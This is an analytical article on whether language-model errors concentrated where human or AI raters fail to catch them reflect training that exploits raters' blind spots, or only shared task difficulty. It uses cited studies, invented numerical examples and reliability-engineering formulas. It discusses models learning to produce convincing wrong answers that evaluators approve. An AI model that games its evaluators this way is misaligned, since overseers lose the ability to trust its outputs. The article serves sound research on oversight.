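# Task difficulty as an alternative explanation for model errors that raters fail to catch

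## What do errors in hard-to-check places seem to show, and what else could cause them?

Developers train most language models partly on human judgments, which makes the kinds of output people approve of more common. People sometimes approve of wrong outputs, so a model may end up making the mistakes its judges overlook. Where the model's errors fall may show signs of this. Suppose a model writes short programs to solve puzzles, and computer science students decide whether each program works. They have ten minutes and can run the program on their own test inputs. A thorough check later finds that most of the wrong programs were for problems the students struggled to test, such as those with enormous inputs or a dozen special cases. This pattern suggests the model may have learned where its judges are weak, but such problems are also harder to program, and a model trained without human judgments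 would probably fail on them more often too.

### How rewarding approval can favour missed errors

The usual method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers collect evaluations from raters, the people (or sometimes models) who judge outputs. They train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Then they adjust the language model until it scores well with the reward model. The score tracks what raters think is correct, which is usually close to what is correct. But raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow, or rate a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

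An invented example illustrates the effect of the second kind of mistake. A model writes 100 programs for one problem: 40 are correct, 30 crash on almost any input, and 30 fail only on very large inputs. Raters approve 90% of the correct programs, 5% of those that crash and 85% of those that fail on large inputs. If one round of training makes the model write programs in the same proportions as the approved ones, the correct share rises from 40% to 57%. Crashing programs fall from 30% to 2%, while programs that fail on large inputs rise from 30% to 40%. The model is correct more often, but its remaining errors are much harder to catch, with raters now approving 81% of wrong programs, up from 45%. Rewarding true correctness would have reduced both kinds of wrong program.

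Optimization against raters occurs when training rewards approval and so favours the errors that raters miss. It does not require the model to know that it has raters or to want to fool them. Wen and colleagues, who looked for the effect in an experiment with human raters, call it unintended, meaning that developers do not set out to produce it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) claims that optimization concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The inference examined here goes the other way, from the observation that errors cluster where checking is weak to the conclusion that training has exploited the raters. That inference could be weak even if the paper's claim is entirely right, because other causes produce the same pattern.

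### Verifiability, two kinds of difficulty, and false approval

An item is a single task or question, and its verifiability is how reliably a given rater, with given time and tools, can tell a correct output from a wrong one. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The benchmark that supplied the problems comes with about 34 tests per problem, written by people under no time limit. The same program is therefore hard to verify for a student with ten minutes and easy to verify for anyone who has the full set of tests. Wei notes more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key, or a set of tests with good coverage, turns a tedious check into a quick one.

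Solving difficulty is how likely solvers of a stated kind are to get an item wrong. Checking difficulty is how likely raters of a stated kind are to misjudge an output on it. The two can differ widely. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, gave models the scrambled word "elmtweoascnednkg", which about 97% of ordinary people would fail to unscramble, by the paper's scale of human expectations. Almost anyone shown the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by counting letters. Wei gives cases where checking is about as hard as solving, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics problems, compares three models' success at writing solution steps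 with their success at checking those same steps. All three were better at checking than at solving, although the reverse was true on a few individual problems.

The false approval rate, usually called the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. It is easy to misread because it can rise even as raters accept fewer wrong outputs. If a model writes 60 wrong programs in 100 and raters accept 18 of them, the rate is 30%. If a better model writes 20 wrong programs in 100 and raters accept 12, the rate doubles to 60%, although raters have accepted six fewer wrong programs.

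### Difficulty as a common cause

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) discusses a medical example. People who have had several severe COVID-19 infections may have more strokes than other people. But they might have had more strokes without any infection, because they may carry risk factors for stroke that also make infection more likely.

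The programming case has the same causal structure. Difficult problems may have very large inputs, special cases or an unfamiliar algorithm, and these features lead both to errors by the model writing the program and to failures by the rater testing it. Anyone who records only model errors and rater failures, without measuring difficulty, will therefore find that the two tend to occur together even though neither causes the other.

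Epidemiologists call a common cause such as difficulty a fork, a term that *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* defines in its glossary. The route from rater failure through difficulty to model error is a back-door path. Comparing only items of equal difficulty blocks this path, but only to the extent that difficulty is measured accurately. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* uses the term residual confounding for the bias that remains when researchers measure or model a confounder badly, and a crude difficulty score will leave some of this bias.

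The explanation based on optimization against raters adds a causal link from rater failure during training to model error. The dispute is over whether that link exists in a given case, and how much of the concentration of errors in hard-to-check places it explains.

### Four explanations

Four accounts of such a cluster are worth separating:

1. Items that are hard to solve are also hard to check, so errors and missed errors pile up on the same items.
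2. A more capable model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and the errors it still makes are subtler.
3. Training teaches a model less where feedback is poor, so more errors survive there.
4. Training rewards approval, and so favours the errors that raters miss.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues provide evidence that difficulty affects both models and raters. They tested 32 models on five kinds of task, from addition to science questions. Correctness fell as difficulty rose, even for the raw models, which had received no human feedback. In a separate study, they asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge models' answers. People did not reject more answers as the items got harder, although more of the answers were wrong. Missed errors were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

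That result may not apply to every rater. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models both as solvers and as raters, and sorted problems into four bands of difficulty. The share of wrong answers that the model raters rejected showed no clear trend across the bands. Harder problems instead led them to reject more correct answers, often because the rater compared the answer with its own incorrect solution. For such raters, difficulty may have little or no effect on false approval.

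The same experiments give the clearest numbers for the second explanation. On a common set of problems, one rater, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it to a tidy wrong answer. Capability may not explain the whole difference, because the study used instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning often includes training on human preferences.

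Poor feedback can leave errors behind without anything being exploited. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, describes the mechanism as a lack of practice: a model improves quickly on tasks where an automatic process can reward each attempt, and lags on the rest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the mathematics for a common training algorithm. For a single problem, let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong. Let *J* be the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then

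d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the spread of the rewards. With *J* above zero, wrong attempts die out, and a smaller *J* mostly slows this down. Take a problem on which half the attempts are wrong. A checker that accepts 90% of correct and 80% of wrong attempts teaches at about a fifth of the speed of one that accepts 90% and 20%. At *J* = 0 learning stops. Below zero, where the checker prefers wrong attempts to right ones, the wrong ones take over. Rad and colleagues reproduced the switch at zero by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python.

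A negative *J* is the crudest form of optimization against raters. A positive *J* does not rule out such optimization, because the formula treats all wrong attempts alike. In the invented example of 100 programs, the false approval rate rose from 45% to 81% even though *J* was 0.45 and correctness also rose.

Slow learning and exploitation are also hard to tell apart in experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model on short programming problems and reversed the rewards at random for whole groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, though the uncertainty range includes a loss of nearly three. Replacing the real tests with a small model's guesses about their results was far more harmful. The trained model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 with real tests and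 0.487 before training, so it missed about half of the possible gain. A model can learn to exploit a particular judge's consistent mistakes, whereas random reversals have no stable pattern to learn. The missing gain could therefore come from rewards that taught the model poorly, from exploitation of the small judge, or from both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because it had only one run per judge.

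### What each explanation predicts at equal difficulty

Holding difficulty fixed here means comparing problems that are equally hard to solve but differ in how hard they are to check. For example, solvers might fail two problems equally often, but one comes with a full set of tests while the other leaves raters to write their own. Fixing checking difficulty as well would remove the variation needed to detect an effect of optimizing for approval. A second comparison uses the same problems for the approval-trained model and a reference model that never trained on the raters' approval.

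| Explanation | Items equally hard to solve, some well checked and some badly | Identical items, trained model beside a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Equal error rates | Both models show the cluster, with equal false approval rates |
| More capable model, subtler errors | Roughly equal error rates | The more capable model makes fewer errors and has a higher false approval rate, whatever reward trained it |
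| Weaker training where feedback is poor | More errors on the badly checked items | The trained model gains less on badly checked items, but its errors there are no harder to catch |
| Optimization against raters | More errors on the badly checked items, mostly of kinds that raters miss | The trained model's false approval rate exceeds that of an equally capable reference model |

If a model makes more errors on badly checked items than on well-checked items of equal difficulty, that counts against shared difficulty, but either weaker training or optimization could still explain it. A higher false approval rate on identical items counts against weaker training, but a more capable model would also produce it. Only a comparison with a reference model of similar capability can distinguish optimization from greater capability.

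Difficulty and optimization can also both contribute to these errors, and one may add to the other's effect. Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less of what matters as programming problems get harder, so difficulty can create gaps in checking that a model then learns to exploit in training. A model may first write programs that fail on enormous inputs because programs that handle them are hard to write. If the raters never try an enormous input, training won't penalize the failure.

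## Are problems that are hard to solve also hard to check?

Difficulty can produce a cluster of missed errors only if the problems a model fails to solve also tend to be ones its raters fail to check correctly. They often are, but some hard problems are trivial to check and some easy ones are not. The effect of difficulty on false approvals also depends on the kind of rater.

### Why a hard problem can trouble both solver and rater

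Many raters check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two, and if they can't solve the problem, the comparison misleads them. To look for this, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had a second model read the written reasoning of GPT-4o, one of their 15 raters, in cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of those rejections contained a mistake GPT-4o had made while working out its own answer. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder.

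Suppose a rater checks answers only by solving the problem and comparing results. The rater solves the problem with probability *s*, and when the rater and the model both fail, they reach the same wrong answer with probability *c*. The rater then approves a correct answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *s*)*c*. If *c* is 10% and a harder problem lowers *s* from 90% to 30%, approval of correct answers also falls from 90% to 30%, while approval of wrong answers rises only from 1% to 7%.

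Raters miss more errors when their own wrong answers are likely to match the model's. If a question has three options, only two are wrong, so a rater and a model that both fail will agree about half the time. Approval of wrong answers then rises from 5% to 35%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why their raters did worse than chance on some hard questions with few options.

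Length also makes a solution harder both to get right and to check. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, a five-step solution is entirely correct about 90% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 36% of the time. A rater with ten minutes can spend two minutes on each step of the short solution but only twelve seconds on each step of the long one. In the olympiad solutions collected for *Hard2Verify*, models usually started correctly and went wrong after a few steps, so a rater who reads only the first few steps will miss most of the errors.

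The same benchmark shows that careful checking takes sustained reasoning. One rater, gpt-oss-120B, scored 61 when set to reason briefly and 75 when set to reason at length, on a scale that gives high scores only to raters that both accept correct steps and reject wrong ones. Pooling up to 16 brief judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B by majority vote was hardly better than using a single one.

Some problems are hard because they need knowledge that few people have, and a rater without that knowledge can't easily judge the answer either. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave clinicians 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly. Two clinicians worked on each question, reading the model's long answer and spending a median of 29 minutes with internet access. One clinician answered the whole set and matched the official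 answer 52% of the time, while nine others shared the second role and matched it between 51% and 59% of the time. With five options per question, they did far better than guessing but still disagreed with the answer key on nearly half the questions.

### When checking is the easier task, and when it isn't

None of these links is a law. Solving difficulty and checking difficulty can come in any combination:

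| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to produce | Name an odd number. The last digit settles it. | Draw two networks that differ in structure. An arbitrary pair may look alike on every quick test. |
| Hard to produce | Find the factors of 8,633. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms them. | Prove an olympiad theorem. Someone has to examine every step. |

Factoring is the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues use it too. The odd number and the two networks come from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A network here is a set of dots joined by lines, and two networks have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Producing two that differ is easy: give one of them an extra line. But a rater who receives an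 arbitrary pair, with equal numbers of dots and lines, may have to consider a great many relabellings. Ten dots already allow 3.6 million. (Chandak and colleagues call this check NP-hard, which is more than complexity theorists have proved.)

The network example also shows that the difficulty of checking depends partly on the output. If the solver adds a line, the rater only has to count, but if the solver offers two intricate networks with the same number of lines, the answer is hard to check. A model can therefore make its work easier or harder to check on the same task.

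People often assume that checking is easier than solving, and for problems with a single correct answer this is nearly guaranteed. Anyone who can solve such a problem can check someone else's answer by comparing it with their own, so checking can't be much harder than solving. But solving can be much harder than checking, because someone who can only check may have to try an enormous number of candidates before finding the right one.

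The guarantee no longer holds when a problem has many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues compare producing an answer to throwing a dart and checking one to drawing the exact edge of the board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its edge may be no easier to draw. They formalise this with a solver that guesses at random and asks a perfect checker about each guess. If *S* is the number of possible answers and *A* the number of correct ones, the solver needs *S*/*A* guesses on average. When one answer in ten is correct, that means ten guesses, however hard checking is. But a large number of correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard, since half of all whole numbers are odd and odd numbers are easy to recognise.

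Chandak and colleagues also measured both solving and checking, using a family of models of different sizes on each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with up to ten options, and the hardest level of MATH, which has competition problems. They tested solving by hiding the options and asking for an answer, and checking by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. The two scores were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking than at solving.

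However, their scoring made checking look harder than making a single judgment. A model earned credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. With nine wrong options, a rater that rejects each one 95% of the time will reject all nine only 63% of the time. *Hard2Verify*, which scored each step separately, found checking easier than solving.

Task difficulty can confound some studies more than others, depending on the kind of task. Models make many errors on hard anagrams or factoring problems, but raters catch nearly all of them. On specialist exam questions or long proofs, difficulty can plausibly cause both the errors and the raters' failure to notice them.

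### Why only false approvals count

A rater can misjudge an answer by approving a wrong one or by rejecting a correct one. Many studies combine the two into a single accuracy figure, which can create the appearance of a cluster. Here is an invented case, with 100 easy and 100 hard problems and one answer to each:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by the model | 20 | 60 |
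| Wrong answers the rater approves | 8 (40% of the wrong ones) | 24 (40% of the wrong ones) |
| Correct answers the rater rejects | 4 (5% of the correct ones) | 16 (40% of the correct ones) |
| All misjudged answers | 12 | 40 |

A wrong answer has a 40% chance of being approved on both the easy and the hard problems. But the model is wrong three times as often on the hard problems, and the rater misjudges more than three times as many answers there. Anyone who measures verifiability by the rater's overall accuracy will therefore wrongly conclude that the model's errors are concentrated where checking is weak.

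When a rater rejects a correct answer, there is no model error to miss. The relevant correlation is between the chance that the model gets an item wrong and the chance that a rater would approve a wrong answer to that item. A covariance formula can express this relationship exactly. In the invented case, the correlation is zero. False rejections still matter for training because they slow learning.

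Counting missed errors is also misleading. The rater misses 8 errors on the easy problems and 24 on the hard ones only because the hard ones have three times as many errors to miss. To show that hard problems are harder to check in the relevant sense, a study has to report the share of wrong answers the rater approves at each level of difficulty.

### What harder problems do to AI raters

Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured that share on a large scale. They collected 4,444 problems with known answers: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 exam questions from many subjects, and 901 in verbal and logical reasoning. Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers sorted the problems into four difficulty bands by the average success rate across all the models. Every model then judged up to eight sampled answers per problem from each model, without seeing the official answer. Where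 possible, half of the sampled answers were wrong.

Their main finding is that harder problems lead to more false rejections but no consistent change in false approvals. This is roughly what one would expect if raters solve each problem themselves and compare their answer with the model's. When such a rater fails to solve an open-ended mathematics problem, its answer will usually differ from the model's, so it will usually reject the model's answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

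But raters must do more than solve the problem and compare answers. A rater that did nothing else would approve a wrong answer only when it had made the same mistake, and Qwen2.5-72B is unlikely to have approved 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions by coincidence. Raters also read the solution, and a well-argued one can persuade them to accept its wrong conclusion.

The lack of a clear trend is surprising given which models produced the wrong answers. Strong models make few errors on easy problems, so most wrong answers to those problems come from weak models, whose errors are easier to catch. This alone should have made raters look better at catching errors on easy problems. Another effect probably offset this, such as raters rejecting more answers, right or wrong, when a problem is hard.

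The result also changed with the kind of rater. Zhou, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes. In all three subject areas, both models approved more wrong answers as problems got harder, as the shared-difficulty explanation requires. Part of that trend may arise because weak models made a larger share of the errors on easy problems. Even so, it is not safe to generalize from the lack of a link in the main experiment, especially now that raters that reason at length are common.

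Being good at solving problems helped raters most on problems of medium difficulty. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. On harder problems, this benefit disappeared. In one group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged answers with an accuracy of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1, so knowing the answer does not guarantee that a rater will recognise the error in someone else's.

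### Why stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The strength of the model that wrote the answer had a much clearer effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. A simple comparison like this could instead reflect problem difficulty, since strong models may fail only on hard problems, where errors may be harder to catch.

To avoid this, Zhou, Xu and colleagues kept only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer per model at random, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Each model's errors therefore came from the same problems, weighted equally, so a difference in the problems can't explain the drop from 68% to 17%.

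The errors themselves differed between weaker and stronger models. The researchers had another model search nearly 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in the answers from stronger models. A rater can catch a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but often needs to know it to catch a mistake in a consistent argument. The decline in detection appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every rater, including the two that reason at length. It also persisted when the researchers changed the raters' instructions.

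Some of the official answers may be wrong. If a strong model solves one of those problems correctly, its answer is marked wrong, and a rater that approves it seems to have missed an error. Such cases should make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors than of a weak model's, but they would have to be very common to explain the gap. If the rater approved every mislabelled answer and 32% of the truly wrong ones, the same share as for Llama-3.1-8B, about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors would have to be correct answers to bring its approval rate to 83%.

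The effect is large enough to change how models compare after checking. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than that of the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o removed the answers it marked wrong, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. Checking helped the weaker model more because more of its errors were easy to find.

*Hard2Verify* shows a similar pattern at a higher level of mathematics. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems, divided into 1,860 steps that human experts graded. The three models also rated one another's solutions and their own. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, with only 4 flawless solutions out of 72. Solving ability was not the only factor, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made the errors that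 were hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions.

Weak raters were nearly useless on this material. Many of the 29 that the researchers tested accepted almost every step. The scores of Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. It rejected almost nothing, whereas the raters of Zhou, Xu and colleagues often rejected good work because they had failed to solve the problem themselves. This suggests that when a problem is far too hard for a rater, it may stop comparing answers and accept the solution it is given.

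Comparing scores on *Hard2Verify* and an older benchmark, ProcessBench, can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a rater built for mathematics, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in a solution on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Harder problems may well have contributed to the fall, but *Hard2Verify* also uses stronger models to write the solutions, and 78.5% of its items are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

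A single model's overall strength is the same on every problem, so unlike difficulty, it can't explain why the model's errors gather on some problems and not on others. Strength matters when someone compares two models, or one model before and after training.

If the same pattern holds across subjects within one model, errors would be most common where raters catch them most easily, which would even make a cluster less likely. For example, a model that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry would make few algebra errors, which raters would often miss, and many geometry errors, which would be easier to spot.

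### Do people react to difficulty in the same way?

There is less evidence from humans, and it suggests a somewhat different answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues ran two surveys for their 2024 study in *Nature*. In the first, people estimated how hard various questions were. In the second, people marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or not a real answer, or said they were unsure. The models dated from 2023 or earlier.

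People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study, they often accepted wrong answers to those questions even when they could say they weren't sure. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time, but that range does not separate wrong answers they accepted from correct answers they rejected.

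If people reject the same share of answers at every difficulty, that share limits how many errors they can catch on hard problems. If they reject 30 of every 100 answers and 20 of the easy answers are wrong, they may have caught all 20. If 70 of the hard answers are wrong, they have caught at most 30, so they have approved at least 57% of the errors. At this rejection rate, a low false approval rate is impossible once most answers are wrong. False approvals still might not rise with difficulty, because people might have rejected mostly correct answers on the easy questions and missed the errors there too. The AI raters in the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues avoided this limit by rejecting more answers as problems got harder, but they also rejected correct ones.

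When Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues scored the models' own answers, they also found that early models often failed by producing something that was not an answer, which needs no checking. Models trained to follow instructions, many of them with human feedback, produced far fewer of these failures and many more plausible wrong answers. This makes a rater's work harder, because some of the errors that people now miss have replaced obvious failures.

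*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people consider difficulty when deciding how much to rely on an AI tool. 577 American adults each saw ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The auction rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought that right was worth.

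More failures lowered the bids, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams lowered their stated general opinion of AI's usefulness more than those who had seen it fail on hard ones. Among people who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI, five failures on easy diagrams also led to lower bids than five failures on hard ones.

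The participants knew which diagrams had failed, so the experiment measured reliance rather than the ability to find errors. As in the survey by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, people noticed difficulty but mostly did not act on it. The comparison is loose, because a rater judging an answer makes a different decision from a customer bidding for a tool, and the experiment could have missed an effect of a cent or two.

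Even experts can fail to catch a model's errors. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* chose their own answers after reading GPT-4's, so their agreement with it gives a rough lower limit on how often they missed its errors. The clinician who answered all 319 questions agreed with the model on about 63% of them, or roughly 201. The model was right on only 64. Even if the clinician agreed with it on all of those, they also agreed with at least 54% of its wrong answers. For the other clinicians, the same calculation gives at least 42%.

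These figures depend on the answer key, which may be wrong in places. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain while the exam was American. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong also tends to pick out questions with faulty keys. Experts missed many errors, but nearly all the questions were hard for the model, so we can't tell from these figures whether experts miss fewer errors on easy questions.

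For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% right. The clinician who answered every question became more sceptical, agreeing with the model 58% of the time instead of 69% and matching the answer key 58% of the time instead of 46%. The others did not change. So at least some raters can correct for difficulty when told how often the model fails, even if they don't do so on their own.

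Programmers did much better than the clinicians. For another part of *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into working programs and kept 325 faulty programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed when used as a rater. They mixed these with 325 correct programs and gave each program to two people with programming expertise. Anyone who called a program faulty had to supply a test that it would fail. Both people's verdicts matched the researchers' labels for 618 of the 650 programs. Even if the other 32 were all faulty, both people recognised 90% of the faults that GPT-4 had missed.

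This is a good reason not to apply the numbers for AI raters directly to people. An AI rater may share the blind spots of the model it judges, especially when the same model inserted the fault, as it did here, while people tend to have different ones. The finding that stronger models make errors that are less visible is more likely to hold for people too, because contradictions and unfinished answers stand out to any attentive reader, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

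It is not yet known whether difficulty itself makes people approve more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues consider it plausible but unconfirmed that people find solutions harder to follow as problems get harder. The answer probably depends heavily on time and tools. The programmers could settle a doubt by running a test, an option the clinicians didn't have. The experts who graded the olympiad solutions for *Hard2Verify* had the official solutions and spent more than 500 hours on the work, or about two and a half hours per solution. A rater with ten minutes and no reference solution is far less equipped to catch errors on a hard problem.

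## How large a correlation can difficulty produce by itself?

Difficulty may well cause some clustering of missed errors, but it might not be enough to cause a cluster as large as the one observed. Reliability engineers worked out the relevant mathematics for a different problem in the 1980s, and it applies to a model and its rater with little change.

### Why separately written programs fail together

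Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program. Suppose each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. A reactor that shuts down when either program calls for it would then be very safe.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million random cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about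 126 such cases.

The students had named mostly the same parts of the problem as the hardest, and some made the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that such joint failures don't require any contact between the teams. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

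P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If one program fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

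The effect is tiny here, but it can be very large when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all programs handle the same 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two random programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, the two programs both fail on 0.37%, which is 110 times as often.

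Difficulty can also vary little across the inputs of a real problem. Engineers seldom have enough programs to estimate *θ*, but programming competitions attract thousands of programs for the same problem. For one fairly simple problem, more than six thousand programs gave a nearly flat difficulty function, so pairs of them would fail together about as often as independence predicts. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used over 2.5 million competition programs written for more than 1,500 problems.

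### From two programs to a model and its rater

Two programmers who use different languages or methods may find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) therefore gives each method its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. This version suits a model and its rater because they do different jobs, and different items may be hard for each.

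Let *s*(*x*) now be the chance that the model gets item *x* wrong, and *c*(*x*) the chance that the rater accepts a wrong answer to it. Assume that the two failures are independent given the item. In other words, the rater's chance of accepting a wrong answer depends on the item but not on which model wrote the answer or what kind of mistake it made. The chance of an error that the rater misses is then *s*(*x*)*c*(*x*) for each item. Averaging over items and using the definition of covariance gives

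P(error and missed) = E[*s*]E[*c*] + Cov(*s*, *c*).

Dividing by the overall error rate E[*s*] gives

false approval rate = E[*c*] + Cov(*s*, *c*)/E[*s*].

Suppose a dataset has 100 easy and 100 hard items. Raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy items and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, so the average of *c* is 40%. The model gets 30 easy and 60 hard items wrong. Raters accept 6 of the 30 easy errors and 36 of the 60 hard ones, for a false approval rate of 42/90, or 46.7%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.03, and dividing it by the error rate of 0.45 gives the 6.7 percentage points above the 40% average. Difficulty alone produces this excess, without any training against the raters.

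### How a better model can have a higher false approval rate

Now let the model improve while the raters stay the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 100 easy items | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong answers to 100 hard items | 60 | 50 |
| Share of errors on hard items | 67% | 96% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 42 | 30.4 |
| False approval rate | 46.7% | 58.5% |

The false approval rate rises by almost 12 points even though raters are as good at catching errors on every item as before. They also accept fewer wrong answers in total. The rate rises only because nearly all the remaining errors are on hard items, where raters were always weak at catching them.

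This differs from a capable model making subtler errors, which would raise *c* on the same item. Here *c* stays fixed for each item, and only the mix of items with errors changes. Both effects can happen at once, and comparing overall false approval rates before and after training can't separate them.

Improvement raises the false approval rate only when it cuts errors on easy items by a larger proportion than errors on hard ones. If the model had halved its errors on both kinds, to 15 on easy items and 30 on hard ones, the rate would have stayed at 46.7%. If it had improved only on the hard items, until it got 30 of each kind wrong, the rate would have fallen to 40%. The change in the rate depends on the ratio of the error rate on hard items to that on easy items, which rises from 2 to 25 in the table. This ratio can easily become large, because a model may almost stop making errors on easy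 items while still failing many hard ones.

### The most that difficulty can explain

The false approval rate is an average of *c* over items, with more weight on items where the model often errs, so it can't be higher than the value of *c* for the items that are hardest to check. In the example, difficulty alone couldn't raise it above 60%. If researchers measured a rate of 70%, either raters had become more likely to accept wrong answers to the same items, or the estimates of *c* were too low.

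Below that ceiling, the size of the effect depends on three quantities. If *ρ* is the correlation between *s* and *c* across items, and *σ* stands for a standard deviation, then

false approval rate − E[*c*] = *ρ* × *σ*(*c*) × *σ*(*s*)/E[*s*].

With only two kinds of item, the correlation in the example is 1. The standard deviation of *c* is 20 percentage points. The last factor, the spread of the model's error rate relative to its average, is 0.33 before the improvement and 0.92 after it, so difficulty adds 6.7 points before and 18.5 points after. If the correlation were 0.3 and the spreads were the same, difficulty would add 2 points before and 5.5 points after.

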